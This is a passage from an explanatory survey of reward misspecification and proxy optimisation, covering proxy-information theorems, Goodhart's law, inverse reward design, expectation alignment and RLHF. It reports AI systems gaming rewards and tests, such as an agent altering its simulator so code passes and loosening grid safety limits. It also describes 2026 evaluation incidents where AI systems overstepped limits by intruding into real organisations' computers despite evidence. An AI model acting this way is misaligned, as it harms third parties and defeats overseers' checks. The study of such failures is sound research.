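In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy does harm and suggests that such cases make it difficult to apply decision theory in general. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Neth thought it equally worthwhile to study proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the true utility. Cross and colleagues showed that these proxies can fail too, so a designer cannot be sure of avoiding the problem by naming every attribute. In one of their examples, developers train an AI to manage a restaurant and to care about both the number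 of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If it gives the number of meals too much weight, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If people value at least one of these states at or below some level η, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still leads the system to a state no better than η. Cross and colleagues proved that such proxies exist but did not estimate how often training would produce one. A designer who knew which combinations of meals and satisfaction were possible could check which one her weights would lead to.

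The environment's dynamics can determine whether a small error in an objective matters. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a proxy gives a large reward M for reaching a final goal and M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate goal that has no value in itself. If the system can reach the final goal only once every 100 steps, pursuing it earns about M/100 per step, so the system scores more by staying at the intermediate goal forever. If it could reach the final goal every 10 steps, it would score more under the same proxy by pursuing the final goal.

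### An objective fixed in advance

Marklund and colleagues, whose *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supplied the notation for expected scores, made the designer's ignorance an explicit assumption. They treat both the true reward r* and the real dynamics ρ* as random, and require the proxy r̂ to be independent of the dynamics given the true reward:

r̂ ⊥ ρ* | r*

The condition means that someone who already knew what the designer valued would learn nothing about the world from reading the proxy. A hospital manager's proxy meets it if she lists what she wants without considering what a scheduler could do to the waiting list. If she adds a penalty because she has learned that patients who are turned away don't return, the proxy no longer meets the condition. The AI system, by contrast, knows ρ* and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

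In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is to have few power cuts and code that passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that the code still passes, which leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. As in the hospital example, a designer could close each loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many to list in advance.

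The theorems define catastrophe using two reference values. V₀ is the expected true reward of the best policy anyone could choose with no information about the world or the designer's values. For example, a humanoid robot running on an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. V̄ is the expected true reward if a very capable system maximised the best reward function anyone could choose with no such information. V̄ is normally far below V₀, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world until it contained almost nothing that people value. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below the *safety threshold*, V†, which lies between V̄ and V₀.

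Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) later proposed different reference values in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The upper one is the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Under this definition, the degree of a catastrophe is roughly the extent to which the agent undoes what people have achieved. The theorems below use the earlier definition.

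### How much information a safe objective needs

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability of it that any policy can achieve. Because the dynamics are uncertain, Marklund and colleagues average this probability over the dynamics that might be real. Let p_att be the highest such average for any outcome. p_att is small if nobody can predict which outcomes the system will be able to reach.

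Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the reward of every other, and that the true reward is independent of what the system can attain. The system's expected true reward can then reach V† only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. It measures how many bits about the designer's values the proxy contains, and a designer who communicates her values in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the system pursues the arbitrary goal that defines V̄. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied here to two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b:

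KL(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For example, let the safety threshold be 0.5, the baseline V̄ + σ/2 be 0.01 and p_att be one in a million. The divergence is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p_att gives about 2.3 million bits.

The divergence is the amount of information needed to identify an acceptable outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, identifying one with certainty takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. The 2.33 bits are the minimum needed to be right half the time, compared with 1% of the time for a random guess.

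The factor 1/p_att appears because the outcome that the proxy ranks highest may be impossible. The system will then pursue the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which may be far down the list. In a simplified version of the proof, Marklund and colleagues give every outcome one of a million labels at random. Only outcomes with one label are attainable, and the designer does not know which. She therefore has to make sure, for every label, that the top-ranked outcome with that label is likely to be acceptable. This requires 2.33 bits per label, or about 2.3 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues call the result a contingency plan.

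The total is about 290 kilobytes. Each choice a person makes between two options provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices. The total depends much more on attainability than on the baseline. Making the baseline a hundred times smaller raises the total to 5.6 million bits, while making p_att a hundred times smaller raises it to 233 million.

Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher. They estimate that describing one complete coding-agent run might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of runs. However, the divergence measures how rare acceptable outcomes are, not how long it takes to describe one, so it reaches terabytes only if acceptable runs are extremely rare. That is possible if the comparison includes every string of data that a log could contain, but most of those strings would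 never occur.

### How much foresight would save

Since a large 1/p_att can reflect ignorance of what is attainable, a designer who knew more might need far less information. Theorem 1 doesn't prove this, because it gives a minimum for proxies written without such knowledge, but the simplified case suggests how large the reduction could be. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable and one in a million is attainable, one in 100 million is both. A designer who could recognise both properties could go through a numbered list of outcomes, find the first with both, and reward only that one. Writing down its number would take fewer than 30 bits on average.

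Foresight can't remove the whole factor, however, because chance makes some outcomes hard to attain. If a run of events includes 20 fair coin tosses, no policy can produce any particular run with probability above about one in a million. Theorem 1 still applies when everyone knows the dynamics, because a proxy can't depend on something that never varies. The designer of a proxy for this random world would still need more than two million bits, however good her world model. In a known world without chance, some outcome has an attainability of 1, and the minimum falls to 2.33 bits.

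Most chance events make no difference to anyone, so a designer should be able to treat runs that differ only in trivial details as a single outcome. Theorem 2 allows this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true reward, and replacing the attainability of an outcome with the attainability of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would help little. If the world is deterministic, and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to attain than any of its members.

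The size of the requirement depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes and that each has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Neither extreme is realistic. A hospital that can treat a patient at 9:00 can probably also treat her at 9:05, but something that prevents one appointment will not always prevent the other. The theorems prove that the requirement can be enormous, but not that it usually is, because they do not establish how closely real outcomes resemble either case.

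The designer also has to foresee what a very capable system could attain, because the definition of attainability considers every possible policy, and this is harder than predicting what her own staff would do. Partial knowledge would still help. If she could narrow the million labels to a thousand, the requirement in the simplified case would fall by a factor of a thousand.

The designer must also use what she knows when she writes the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes *empirical uncertainty*, where the designer lacks facts about the world, from *specification uncertainty*, where she could describe the world correctly given enough time but has not yet done so. An engineer may know that software can change a grid's safety limits and still write a proxy that doesn't account for it. A better world model would not fix this unless she used it to check the objective.

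### Optimising less

The danger in these results comes from a system that pursues its proxy without restraint. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that holds back. It starts from P₀, which chooses at random among the best policies available without information, and then picks the probability distribution over policies, P, that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

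The second term penalises the system for moving away from its starting point, and λ sets how hard it optimises. The theorem assumes that some starting policies have a chance of being truly better than others. Under that assumption, some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher expected true reward than V₀, however few bits the designer can supply. So a proxy that would be catastrophic under full optimisation can still improve on a policy that uses no information.

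*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a text generator that can produce three outputs. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest score. The generator starts with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The rule above multiplies each probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

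| λ | Probability of the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation mostly moves probability from the second output to the first, which is a real improvement, but strong optimisation finds the rare output that exploits the flaw. Theorem 3 guarantees that a suitable λ exists for some proxy, but gives no method for finding it. The proof shows only that the true reward starts to rise as λ increases from zero, so the guaranteed gain may be tiny.

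The rise and fall in the table illustrate Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how common the pattern is. They trained agents on proxies at varying distances from the true reward, in small artificial environments including grids and randomly generated networks of states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

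The paper's geometric explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat walls, and the environment's dynamics determine where the walls are. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The risk grows as training continues and the policy meets more walls.

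Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to work out when to stop training. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle she thinks could separate the proxy's direction from the true one. Training ends when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. If θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection. The calculation also depends on the dynamics, which determine the directions a policy can move in and therefore how the angle is measured, so the designer still needs a world model as well as θ.

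Restricting the system's options is another way to limit optimisation. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of their theorems. When a system can choose from a continuous range of policies, the only unhackable proxies either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. When it chooses from a finite list, a more useful unhackable proxy exists under mild conditions. The first theorem holds in any environment, so it applies even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

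Whether limited optimisation works also depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal, especially on how common very large gaps are.

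*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied a similar analysis to language models, which developers often train with a penalty like the one in Theorem 3. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough, relaxing the penalty can produce arbitrarily high true utility. If they are more common, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the model was before this training. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, but they warned that this might not be true of future reward models.

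### Where the assumptions may fail

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. This is doubtful if it means that real objectives contain no knowledge of the environment. Engineers and raters know a great deal about the world, and developers revise rewards after watching systems exploit them. Each revision violates the theorem's assumption that the proxy is independent of the dynamics. The best reply is that these revisions cover loopholes somebody has already seen, and a more capable system will reach outcomes nobody has observed. The theorem may therefore apply quite well to new outcomes even if it overstates the danger from familiar ones.

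Theorem 1 also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives reasons to expect that the two are related. People need oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there, and they have long changed their surroundings to suit themselves. The present state of the world is therefore evidence about human values. A system that learned from this evidence would need less information from its designer, but it would have to treat its proxy as incomplete to use the evidence.

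The theorems also concern an objective that stays fixed after the designer writes it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could keep learning what people want while it works, and could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then not need to plan for every attainable outcome in advance, because she could give her opinion once it was clearer which outcomes were attainable. This has the same weakness as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, because she has to notice a problem before the damage is done.

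All three theorems describe a system that deliberately maximises its proxy, either fully or with a penalty. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system may have learned behaviour that scored well in training without pursuing the reward, or anything else, as a goal. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. They also count stopping training early as a way of limiting capabilities, so a system trained for a limited time may be closer to the cautious optimiser of Theorem 3 than to the unrestrained one of Theorem 1.

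## What do hand-written objectives miss, and can a system correct for it?

In experiments, many plausible hand-written objectives fail once a system becomes good enough at pursuing them, though some are harmless. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. They chose a true reward for each task, then trained neural networks on nine proxies in total, each of which differed from the true reward in a way a designer might overlook.

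### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes everything that matters but gets the relative importance wrong, for example by penalising the acceleration of cars too lightly to limit carbon emissions. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time as a measure of congestion. In an error of *scope*, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

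The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed where an on-ramp joins a highway. The network controlled a few of the cars, and the rest followed a standard model of human driving. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, but larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. An example with invented figures shows why stopping scores well. Suppose there are 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, every car travels at 20 metres per second and takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the highway cars speed up to 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the ramp car waits for ten minutes. Average speed rises from 20 to 23.8 metres per second, but the average journey lengthens from 50 to 67 seconds.

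With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly. At some size, the proxy reward jumped, the true reward dropped and the network's behavior changed qualitatively, as when it stopped merging. Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions*. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging and no trend that predicted the change, because the small networks had not learned to raise the proxy reward by not merging.

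Four of the five ontological and scope errors did harm, compared with one of the four misweightings. Nine cases are too few to give a general rate, but it makes sense that a designer can more safely misjudge the importance of commute time than leave it out. One of the harmless proxies rewarded the plane in Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and collected points by passing checkpoints. (Some also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

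Two of the five failures depend on whose values count as the true reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see any sign of danger. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, and the true reward reflected the priorities of a patient who needed the cheapest treatment. A designer who predicted these effects perfectly would still have had to decide how much they mattered.

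Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward offers little protection. In most environments Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated even in networks that exploited the proxy. A correlation observed in a system's current behaviour may also fail to hold for new behaviour that a stronger system finds.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors measured how differently a new network would act from a trusted policy in the same situations. The trusted policy was a smaller network whose behaviour people had approved. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. One difficulty is that a new network may act differently because it is better.

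### Rewards built by trial and error

Pan and colleagues introduced their errors deliberately, whereas Booth and colleagues (2023) studied how experts design rewards by trial and error. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, this study shows that flawed rewards are common in practice even when the code contains no mistakes, and that people write their ideas about how to do a task into the reward along with the goal. Such ideas are forecasts, like the belief that shorter routes make hazardous-waste trucks safer. Trial and error removes the forecasts that fail while the designer is watching, but it can't test how the reward will work with a stronger learner or in a different environment.

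*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built them. Several concern rewards for intermediate steps. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return it to the surface. Success is so rare that a system rewarded only for success would have nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly use the game's score as the reward, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring systems stayed near the entrance and killed monsters.

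The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. A system trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there without finishing the race. On average, it scored 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers can't judge a reward without considering the whole environment. If the targets had been in slightly different places, the same reward might have produced a boat that raced.

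In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of AI-controlled units for damaging the enemy. Some enemies have shields that recover over time, so the units learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. After researchers closed this loophole, the systems found a way to break the simulator. The researchers could have known that shield recovery was an ordinary rule of the game and still not foreseen how a system rewarded for damage would exploit it.

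Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the collection does not measure how often rewards fail. It also includes welcome surprises, such as a move by the program AlphaGo that broke a convention of the board game Go and helped it win. A designer who ruled out everything she had not foreseen would also lose such discoveries.

### Requirements that users leave unsaid

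People who give an AI agent instructions in ordinary language leave out even more than reward designers do, because they expect the listener to fill the gaps. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 tests of whether agents meet requirements that a user would expect but does not mention. The tests take place on a simulated phone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's wireless earbuds so that the two of them can wear one each and listen to a podcast together.

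After connecting the earbuds, the agent has to switch the phone from stereo to mono so that each person hears both channels. It also has to centre the balance, which favours the right ear, and resume the podcast, which pauses when the phone switches to mono. An agent can work all this out by checking the settings and predicting what each listener will hear.

Other tests involve more serious consequences. For example, a request to delete old documents implicitly excludes files that have no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tests and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per test. Developers have released stronger models since. The scores also overstate how often agents fail at everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tests that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

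A further analysis covered 156 runs in which an agent met some but not all of the requirements, although it could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted without looking for relevant information, such as calendar conflicts. Others turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Giving the models more time to reason produced a gain of at most 1.5 percentage points. Such failures are hard to blame on the user, who had good reason to expect an assistant to check. However, the agents could not ask questions, and doing so might have prevented some of the errors.

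### Telling the causes apart

A badly behaved system may need more training, a better objective or better information. An investigator can test which it needs by using the formula for expected score to work out whether the policy the designer intended or the policy the system followed scores higher on the written objective. She does this twice, first with the designer's beliefs about the dynamics and then with the real dynamics.

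| Higher score under the designer's model | Higher score under the real dynamics | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Intended policy | Intended policy | The system failed to learn or carry out the task |
| Intended policy | Actual policy | The designer was wrong about the dynamics |
| Actual policy | Actual policy | The designer did not work out the consequences of what she believed |

A racing boat that hits a wall and earns few points belongs in the first row. The objective already rewards better driving, so the remedy is more or better training. The same is true of a system that keeps a habit from training in a new setting where it no longer scores well.

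The hospital scheduler belongs in the second row because its designer needed new information about patients to correct the mistake. If the StarCraft researchers knew that shields recover, their case belongs in the third row, because they could have found the problem without learning anything new about the game, by simulating how a strong player would maximize the reward they wrote.

The test can't settle cases like the insulin task, where people who agree about every consequence may still disagree about which policy is better. It can also miss a faulty objective if the system behaves well. The small networks on the highway ramp, for example, did what their designer wanted only because they were bad at raising the proxy.

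Investigators can rarely calculate such scores for an agent that follows instructions in words, but they can change the information it is given and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this after security tests of its AI systems in 2026. The systems were given a fictional scenario, asked to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, and told that they had no internet access. They were in fact on the live internet, and the instructions did not limit where they could look. That omission would have been harmless in a closed simulation, but here the systems gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers.

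Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the incidents to something closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this view, people had given the systems a false premise, and the systems had acted on it, arguably reasonably. By September, further experiments had led the company to change its mind.

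In these experiments, researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points with edited evidence. Evidence that the targets were real mostly did not stop one of the systems, which suggests that a false belief was not the whole explanation for its behavior. At one point in the replay, the system acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without added evidence and 88% with it, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its original route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

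This system had also been reading the evidence selectively. When researchers showed separate copies of it the same pieces of evidence one at a time, the copies judged 79% to be from real systems. During the incident, the system had clearly recognised about 1% as real.

A second system's behaviour depended much more on what it believed. It backed down in every replay when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none when they inserted one that the environment was simulated. A third system had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made this system much less likely to continue.

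Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two faults in the systems, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. These conclusions can both be true, because the testers would have prevented the harm if they had had correct information about the network, and a system that stopped when it found that the premise of its instructions was false would also have prevented it. The replays support blaming both the systems and the test setup, but they can't measure each share exactly, because edited transcripts don't fully reproduce the original conditions and language models graded many of the results.

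### Treating the written reward as evidence

A system can partly allow for what its designer failed to foresee. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the system should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't foresee that the robot might meet lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

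The robot starts with Alice's written weights, w̃, and a model of the environment she designed them for, M̃. Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). If Alice's true weights are w*, the method assumes that she writes w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ) | w̃, M̃])

The expectation is the average true reward Alice would get in M̃ from a robot that followed w̃. She is therefore more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she is thinking about, and β sets how reliably she does so. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability that Alice would write w̃ given each w* by how plausible it found that w* beforehand, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

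Suppose, for example, that Alice can write only "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". The first sends the robot over six dirt cells, and the second sends it over two dirt cells and two grass cells. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1. If the true penalty for a grass cell is 3, the two routes are worth −6 and −8, so with β = 1 Alice writes "avoid grass" with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88. If the grass penalty is only 1, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is about 0.12. If the robot initially thinks the two penalties are equally likely, then after reading "avoid grass" it should be about 88% confident that the grass penalty is 3.

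The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. No route in M̃ crosses lava, so Alice would have been just as likely to write this reward whatever she thought of it. Suppose the written reward treats lava like dirt, at −1 per cell, and the robot considers −1, −10 and +5 equally likely as the true value of a lava cell. The robot can take a short route over two dirt cells and two lava cells, or a detour over eight dirt cells.

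| Route | Written reward | Average over the three values | Worst of the three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −4 | −6 | −22 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes its objective literally drives through the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average of the possible values, because it ignores how widely they differ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the values it considers plausible, so it takes the detour.

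The training grids contained no lava, while the test grids contained 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even without a lava detector, when only raw measurements of each cell were available. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. In another test, two sensors agreed about every cell in training but disagreed about lava. A robot that took the reward literally relied on one sensor and could drive into lava that looked like something else, while a robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognised.

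Alice no longer needs to foresee lava, but the robot must know which environment she had in mind and roughly how good she is at writing rewards. Its list of candidate rewards must also include one close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that her errors are independent and follow no pattern, although people often repeat the same mistake. Under the worst-case rule, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask Alice a question.

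Inverse reward design adds no information about Alice's values, so it can't supply the millions of bits that a proxy may need before a capable system can safely maximise it. But it can identify situations in which the written reward is uninformative. The instructions in the security tests could have been read this way, because permission to look anywhere in a simulated network gives no information about whether the testers would allow attacks on real companies. To draw that conclusion, a system first has to recognise that it has left the designer's environment, and the system that read the evidence selectively didn't recognise this.

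Later researchers have built on the method. Mechergui and Sreedharan report that Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2021) developed an algorithm that infers a reward from two conflicting sources and aims to balance caution against usefulness. Mahmud and colleagues (2023) used explanations to check and improve how well a reward matches what people want.

### When the designer is wrong about the world

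Alice's beliefs about her training environment were correct but incomplete. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider designers whose beliefs may be false. In their framework, *expectation alignment*, the robot's domain model D^R describes the possible states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The human's domain model D^H describes what the designer believes about these. The designer's *expectations* are limits on how often the robot should visit particular states. For example, "never enter the operating theatre" limits visits to one state to zero, and "deliver the medicine" requires more than zero visits to another.

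A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the designer thinks the robot might choose would meet all her expectations in D^H. It is *misspecified* if, in D^R, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one of her expectations. The definition also covers a designer who is right about the world but misjudges which policy will score best, because it separates her beliefs about the world from her beliefs about how the robot will plan.

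The robot must then meet the expectations rather than maximise the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan criticise inverse reward design for seeking a single reward that suits both the intended and the actual environment, because such a reward may not exist. As with the two switches, this criticism is weaker if the reward scores states instead of actions. A robot could then use the designer's mistaken beliefs as M̃, infer how much she values each state, and apply those values in the real world.

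Their algorithm handles states that the robot must reach and states that it must avoid. Suppose a hospital manager wants a robot to take medicine to intensive care and rewards it for arriving quickly. She believes the main corridor is open, but it is closed, and the only other way is through a waiting room.

1. Using the manager's beliefs, it works out which states the best policies for her reward would visit.
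2. It lists every state that none of those policies visits as possibly forbidden. This list includes the waiting room. A state that one of the policies does visit can't be forbidden, since the manager would then have rejected the reward.
3. It lists every state that all of those policies visit as a possible goal. This list includes intensive care and also the corridor.
4. Using the real layout, it looks for a policy that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there is none, it finds the states that stand in the way and asks the manager about them, for example whether it has to use the corridor.
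5. It updates both lists with her answers and tries again, until it finds a policy or establishes that none will do.

The robot takes the medicine through the waiting room if the manager doesn't mind which way it goes, but if she wants it to stay out of that room, it reports that it can't make the delivery.

The robot carries out these steps with linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem. The unknowns are x(s, a), which measure how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of r(s, a) · x(s, a), and the world model enters as a constraint on every state s:

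Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s)

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, γ is the discount for later steps, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The constraint requires visits to each state to match arrivals there. The first three steps use the T that the manager believes is correct, and the fourth uses the real T. So the algorithm needs two world models, one to interpret the objective and one to act on it.

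Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, including mazes and a world with a moving walkway that the human did not know about. The grids ranged from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 cells. The algorithm used between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the type and size of grid, and even the largest grids took less than five minutes. By design, it never returned a policy that broke an expectation. A modified version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. An older query-based method solved none of the problems within half an hour.

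Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their algorithm with a simplified version of inverse reward design. To save time, they replaced that method's probability calculation with fixed rewards for possible goals and penalties for possibly forbidden states. The simplified version also could not ask questions, while their own algorithm received perfect answers from a simulated user. The results are good evidence that asking helps when a designer is wrong about the environment, but they don't show which method draws better conclusions from the written reward alone.

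Expectation alignment requires even more information about the designer than inverse reward design does. The robot needs a complete model of her beliefs about how the environment works, including the mistaken ones, as well as its own correct model of the environment. The main version of the algorithm also assumes that she expects the robot to plan perfectly. Every state in the robot's model has to correspond to one in hers, so the method can't handle outcomes she has no concept for, which is the difficulty the pointers problem describes.

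Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could learn the designer's beliefs with methods like the one in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy et al., 2018), which estimates people's beliefs about dynamics from their actions. The method treats an apparent mistake as a sensible action under a false belief. If the supervisor with two switches presses the one that leads to the unsafe state, an observer can't tell from this action alone whether she wants that outcome or has confused the switches. An observer who knows from another source that she wants the safe state can infer the confusion and use it to interpret her other actions. The method works best when her goals are already known for some tasks and her beliefs are the same across all tasks. Estimating someone's beliefs about two switches is also far easier than estimating a manager's beliefs about how thousands of patients will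 respond to a new appointment system.

Asking questions avoids some of this guesswork, but the answers also depend on predictions. When the robot asks whether it may cross the waiting room, the manager has to predict how this will affect the people there. If she is wrong, the robot will record her mistake as one of her expectations.

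## What happens when people giving feedback must guess the outcome?

An AI system trained on ratings that people give before they know the outcome of its advice may learn to raise their expectations instead of improving their results, because the advice can change their forecasts. Developers can remove this incentive by showing raters a simulation of what happens next, but they then rely on the simulator's predictions instead of the rater's.

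### Learning a reward from people's choices

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a neural network learns the reward from people's choices, so nobody has to write it by hand. The process has three steps.

1. People see pairs of responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, to fit those choices. They usually assume the rule for choices that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise. With two responses, it gives a person a probability of σ(β · [R(y) − R(y′)]) of preferring y to y′, where R is what a response is worth to her and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If β is 1 and one response is worth 2 more than the other, she picks it 88% of the time.
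3. Developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for the third step, has the chatbot write new responses and adjusts it according to the scores those responses receive. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to fit the recorded choices without a separate reward model.

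A person can judge a joke by reading it, but the value of a television recommendation depends on whether she buys the television and what it turns out to be like. Her rating of the recommendation is *foresight feedback* if she gives it before she knows this, and *hindsight feedback* if she gives it after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the quantity that each kind of rating measures. Let z be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. Let EU(s, z) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in state s and she acts as someone in that state of mind would. Then

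foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) · EU(s, z)

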